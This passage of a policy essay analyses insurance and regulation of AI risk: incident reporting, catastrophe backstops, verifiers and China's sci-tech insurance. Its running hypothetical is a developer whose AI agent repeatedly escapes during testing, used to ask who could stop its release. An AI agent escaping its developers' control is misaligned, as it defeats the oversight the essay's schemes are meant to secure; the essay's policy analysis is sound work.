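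### Reporting accidents and near misses

Schwarcz and Wolff want the state to make companies report AI incidents. Trout and colleagues, who are far more hopeful about insurance, largely agree. They would combine a legal duty to disclose severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

The voluntary part copies an aviation system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year about near misses, according to CSIS. They do so because NASA removes their names and filing a report gives them some protection from punishment. NIST could set up something similar without a new law, and both companies and individual employees could report to it.

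Such a database might still miss Bexley's escapes. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, which is one reason they support compulsory disclosure. But escapes that hurt nobody may not count as severe enough to require disclosure, and under California's law they don't. If a worried engineer reported them anonymously, officials wouldn't know that the agent was Bexley's. A compulsory report naming Bexley could reach officials before the launch, but they would need some other legal power to stop it.

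Reports could be more useful for later models. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began studying confidential claims together and turning the findings into recommended practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that experts widely regard this work as a major cause. These figures alone don't show how much of the fall was due to this work rather than other medical improvements, but they are a good reason to study accidents collectively.

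American competition law already lets insurers pool their claims data, but Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are reluctant to do so because each hopes its own records will help it set better prices than its rivals. Large cyber insurers didn't form a company to share data until 2021. A public reporting duty would get around this reluctance only if officials shared what they learned with insurers. Much of the information that companies must report under the EU's AI Act will go only to the authorities, so insurers may not be able to use it.

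Insurers and officials would also need to know how much companies use their AI systems. Five wrongful payments would be a good record for an agent over 500 million tasks and a much worse one over 5 million. Some failures will never reach a database, because an agent can appear to work normally while making plausible mistakes. Developers also replace their models often, so old reports may be more useful for learning how agents fail than for predicting how often the next one will fail.

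### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report that proposes the database, also sketches a way to pay for AI catastrophes. Its 37 authors include Trout, Weil, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali. Only Trout, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in it.

The report puts more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover, as of March 2026, so insurers have promised to pay for risks they haven't priced. Trout and colleagues fear that after a disaster insurers would suddenly exclude AI, as they excluded terrorism after September 11, and that businesses would stop using it. They estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion came from deaths and destroyed property.

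One proposal is for insurance supervisors to set a deadline for ending silent AI cover, where a policy doesn't state whether it covers AI risks. Lloyd's of London did this for cyber risks in 2019, when it told its insurers to state whether each policy covered them. CSIS supports a similar deadline for AI, though it expects some insurers to respond by excluding AI.

For catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers pay first, then an industry pool, then the government. Their report gives approximate sizes of $500 million and $13 billion for the first two layers in nuclear power, and they note that the proportions in their AI diagram are illustrative. CSIS describes the AI plan as having about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but the $500 million is better read as an example than as a proposed limit.

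A government promise to pay for damage, called a backstop, can make developers less careful. Consider Calder again, which has $20 billion in assets and a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. A $300 million precaution would halve that chance. Suppose a private insurer would pay the first $500 million of the damage, Calder and four other developers would split the next $20 billion equally, and the government would pay the remaining $79.5 billion. An accident would then cost Calder $4 billion instead of its entire $20 billion.

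| Arrangement | What Calder saves each year by taking the precaution | Does it spend $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance or backstop | $100 million | No |
| Three layers, with the government's layer free | $22.5 million | No |
| Three layers, with a fixed government fee of $795 million | $22.5 million | No |
| Three layers, with a government fee that matches the risk | $420 million | Yes |

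The free backstop reduces Calder's incentive to be careful by more than three-quarters. A fixed fee would raise money for the government but leave that incentive unchanged. If the fee always equalled the government's expected payout, the precaution would cut the fee from $795 million to $397.5 million. Calder would also save $2.5 million on its private premium and $20 million on its expected payments to the pool. Together, these savings would make the precaution worth buying.

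Developers might count on a government rescue even if the government refused to create a backstop. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. Trout (2025) adds that developers have less reason to count on a rescue if they expect a disaster to bring harsh new regulation instead.

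A fee that matches the risk is hard to set. American nuclear operators used to pay the government for its protection according to each plant's maximum power output. Trout points out that this gave them a reason to build less powerful plants but not to run them more safely. He proposes charging AI developers for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts and the developers themselves.

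Respondents to the survey would earn more if their answers proved more common than other respondents had predicted. In theory, a person who expects most others to answer honestly earns the most by doing the same. Calder would still want to understate the danger to lower its fee, so the government could ignore Calder's answers when calculating that fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

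Trout would base the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Unless officials also adjusted the fee for each developer's safeguards, his plan would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees. Without that adjustment, Calder could lower its fee by training a smaller model, but not by taking the $300 million precaution.

The state would also have to define the event that triggers payment. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear power plants. CSIS replies that a nuclear accident happens in one known place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in every industry. Vague wording could delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and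 didn't settle until January 2024. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but collect data on losses before deciding its size.

If Bexley belonged to a scheme like Calder's, its insurer, the other developers and the government would all have a reason to object to the new agent. The other developers' reason would be much stronger than the insurer's, because each could lose $4 billion. But if cover were voluntary, Bexley could leave the scheme and release the agent anyway. The government could prevent that by making cover compulsory. It could also demand security measures in return for its promise to pay, as Trout and colleagues suggest. Without such requirements, the scheme would determine who paid for the disaster, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to prevent it.

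### Public minimums with insurers above them

An agency could instead set minimum safety rules and leave insurers to reward developers that do better. Suppose the law forbade the release of any agent that escaped in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs. Bexley's agent escapes 30 times as often as that, so the agency could block it whether or not Bexley had insurance. If Bexley reduced the rate to 1 in 2,000, the release would be legal. An insurer could still refuse to cover Bexley, or charge it more than a rival whose agent escaped once in 20,000 runs.

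This arrangement is demanding because the state would need both experts to choose the limit and the power to enforce it before a release. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both, but even in the EU, developers don't need approval before a release.

Car safety shows how insurers can help raise a public minimum standard. When the insurers' crash-test institute makes its ratings stricter, manufacturers redesign their cars to score well. Regulators can then require the better design from all manufacturers, and the institute can raise its standards again. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in cars from 2010–16 than in those from 1995–99, and they credit much of the improvement to the ratings. The process took many years, though, and AI developers replace their products much faster than carmakers do.

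The OECD.AI post *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers stop excluding AI and make full cover conditional on good risk management. Insurers could use existing guidance, such as NIST's voluntary framework, instead of inventing their own rules. The post presents this approach as a complement to regulation.

Bexley could satisfy many such conditions by documenting the model, testing it for bias and writing a plan for responding to accidents, and still release its agent without finding out why it escapes. A legal limit on escapes would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, but officials would need to check that developers hadn't chosen easy tests.

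The agency could concentrate on the dangers that insurers can't influence, such as criminal misuse and harms that never lead to lawsuits, and leave more everyday mistakes to insurers.

### Making cover depend on a licensed verifier

CSIS wants insurers to base their terms on the findings of independent verification organisations (IVOs), such as those in Connecticut's pilot. AIUC already requires its customers to pass an audit, but the audit uses AIUC's own standard.

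A state might be able to start without a new statute. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for certified AI systems, or to restore cover they had excluded. To give an IVO power over Bexley, though, the legislature would have to require developers to have insurance and insurers to see a certificate before covering them. If the IVO then found the escapes and refused to certify the agent, Bexley couldn't legally release it. Without those requirements, Bexley would risk losing only the banks and hospitals that insist on insured suppliers.

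An IVO that feared losing Bexley's business might overlook the escapes. CSIS thinks insurers would guard against this because their own money would still be at stake. The 2008 financial crisis is a reason to doubt that. According to the OECD.AI post, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage products that they couldn't properly assess, and their guarantees made the products more attractive to investors. The insurers lost heavily. Bexley's insurer might likewise rely on a certificate and skip its own tests, and the bank that bought the agent might treat the insurance as further proof of safety.

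The state could require insurers to repeat some of the IVO's tests, or to choose the IVO themselves. Either rule would make it harder for Bexley to rely on one lenient verifier. But each additional check would take time and money, which small developers would find harder to spare.

### Insurance as industrial policy in China

China's government has involved insurers in AI mainly to speed up AI's development and use. Its March 2026 guidelines contain 20 measures on "sci-tech insurance", which covers the risks of research and new technology, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026). This insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025, and premiums rose by 44 per cent.

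Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026) says the Chinese government wants insurers to share the cost of failed research, trials of new products and patent disputes, so that companies and investors can "act boldly". Wang Guojun, an insurance professor quoted in CCTV Finance's *四部门,联合发布!重点科技领域,重要消息* (2026), said more institutions would need to take part when a risk was too big for one insurer.

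Much of this insurance would cover a company's own losses, not harm to other people. An insurer that covered Bexley against the failure of its project might have to pay if Bexley abandoned the agent, and could save money if Bexley released it. It would therefore have a reason to help Bexley succeed but little reason to protect other people.

Local targets also reward growth, which insurers could achieve without preventing accidents. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's draft plan for 2026–28, *深圳市关于保险业助力科技创新和产业发展的行动方案（2026-2028年）*, aims for premiums from this kind of insurance to grow by more than 10 per cent a year and calls for at least 30 new insurance products annually in AI and other emerging industries.

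Some Chinese insurance is used to improve safety. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2026年本市工业领域网络安全保险服务试点工作的通知* (2026) describes a pilot for industrial companies in which insurers combine cyber cover with a risk assessment beforehand and monitoring during the policy. In Xue's *DeepSeek爆火背后 谁来为风险买单* (2025), an industry source says that insurers' services could make losses less likely in technology insurance generally. But the Shanghai pilot protects factories' computer networks and doesn't give anyone a say over the release of an AI model.

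American supporters of AI insurance also hope to speed adoption, and CSIS calls insurance policy a form of industrial policy. But the CSIS plan would tie insurance to outside checks on AI systems, unlike the Chinese measures that Xinhua and Trivium China describe. Without such checks, cheaper insurance could encourage companies to use more AI but not make it safer.

### Could insurers be more than a supplement?

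In the example of the three layers, Calder's $300 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save its private insurer only $2.5 million. This is a stronger reason to see insurance as a supplement to regulation than Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers' knowledge. The insurer could learn exactly which precaution works from better tests and compulsory reports, but it would still have almost no commercial reason to require it. An agency could order the precaution to protect the public, even if the insurer had little to lose.

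Defenders of insurance can reply that the law could give insurers more to lose. In 2024 Weil proposed extra damages for accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose Bexley's agent escapes after its release and does $2 million of damage, and a court finds that the escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The court could add $100 million to what Bexley owes. If the policy covered that sum, the insurer would have a strong reason to prevent even small escapes. Trout objected that courts would estimate these chances inconsistently, and that developers might spend money on better lawyers instead of better safeguards.

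A risk-based government fee could avoid those problems, because developers would pay it before any accident. Private insurers could inspect Calder's safeguards for the government as well as for themselves, and the government could use their findings to set its fee. Calder would then have a $420 million incentive to take the precaution, even though the insurer's stake remained small. Officials would have to check that the insurer wasn't overstating its customer's safety, but they wouldn't have to inspect every safeguard themselves.

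This reply is partly convincing because regulators also struggle to choose safeguards. Trout adds that insurers will stop spending money on AI risks if those risks prove negligible, whereas a rule can outlast the danger that prompted it. Insurers could therefore do much of the daily work of judging developers' safeguards. The government would still have to set the fee and pay most of the cost of a disaster. Bexley could also pay even a very high fee and release its agent anyway, unless someone had the legal power to stop the release.
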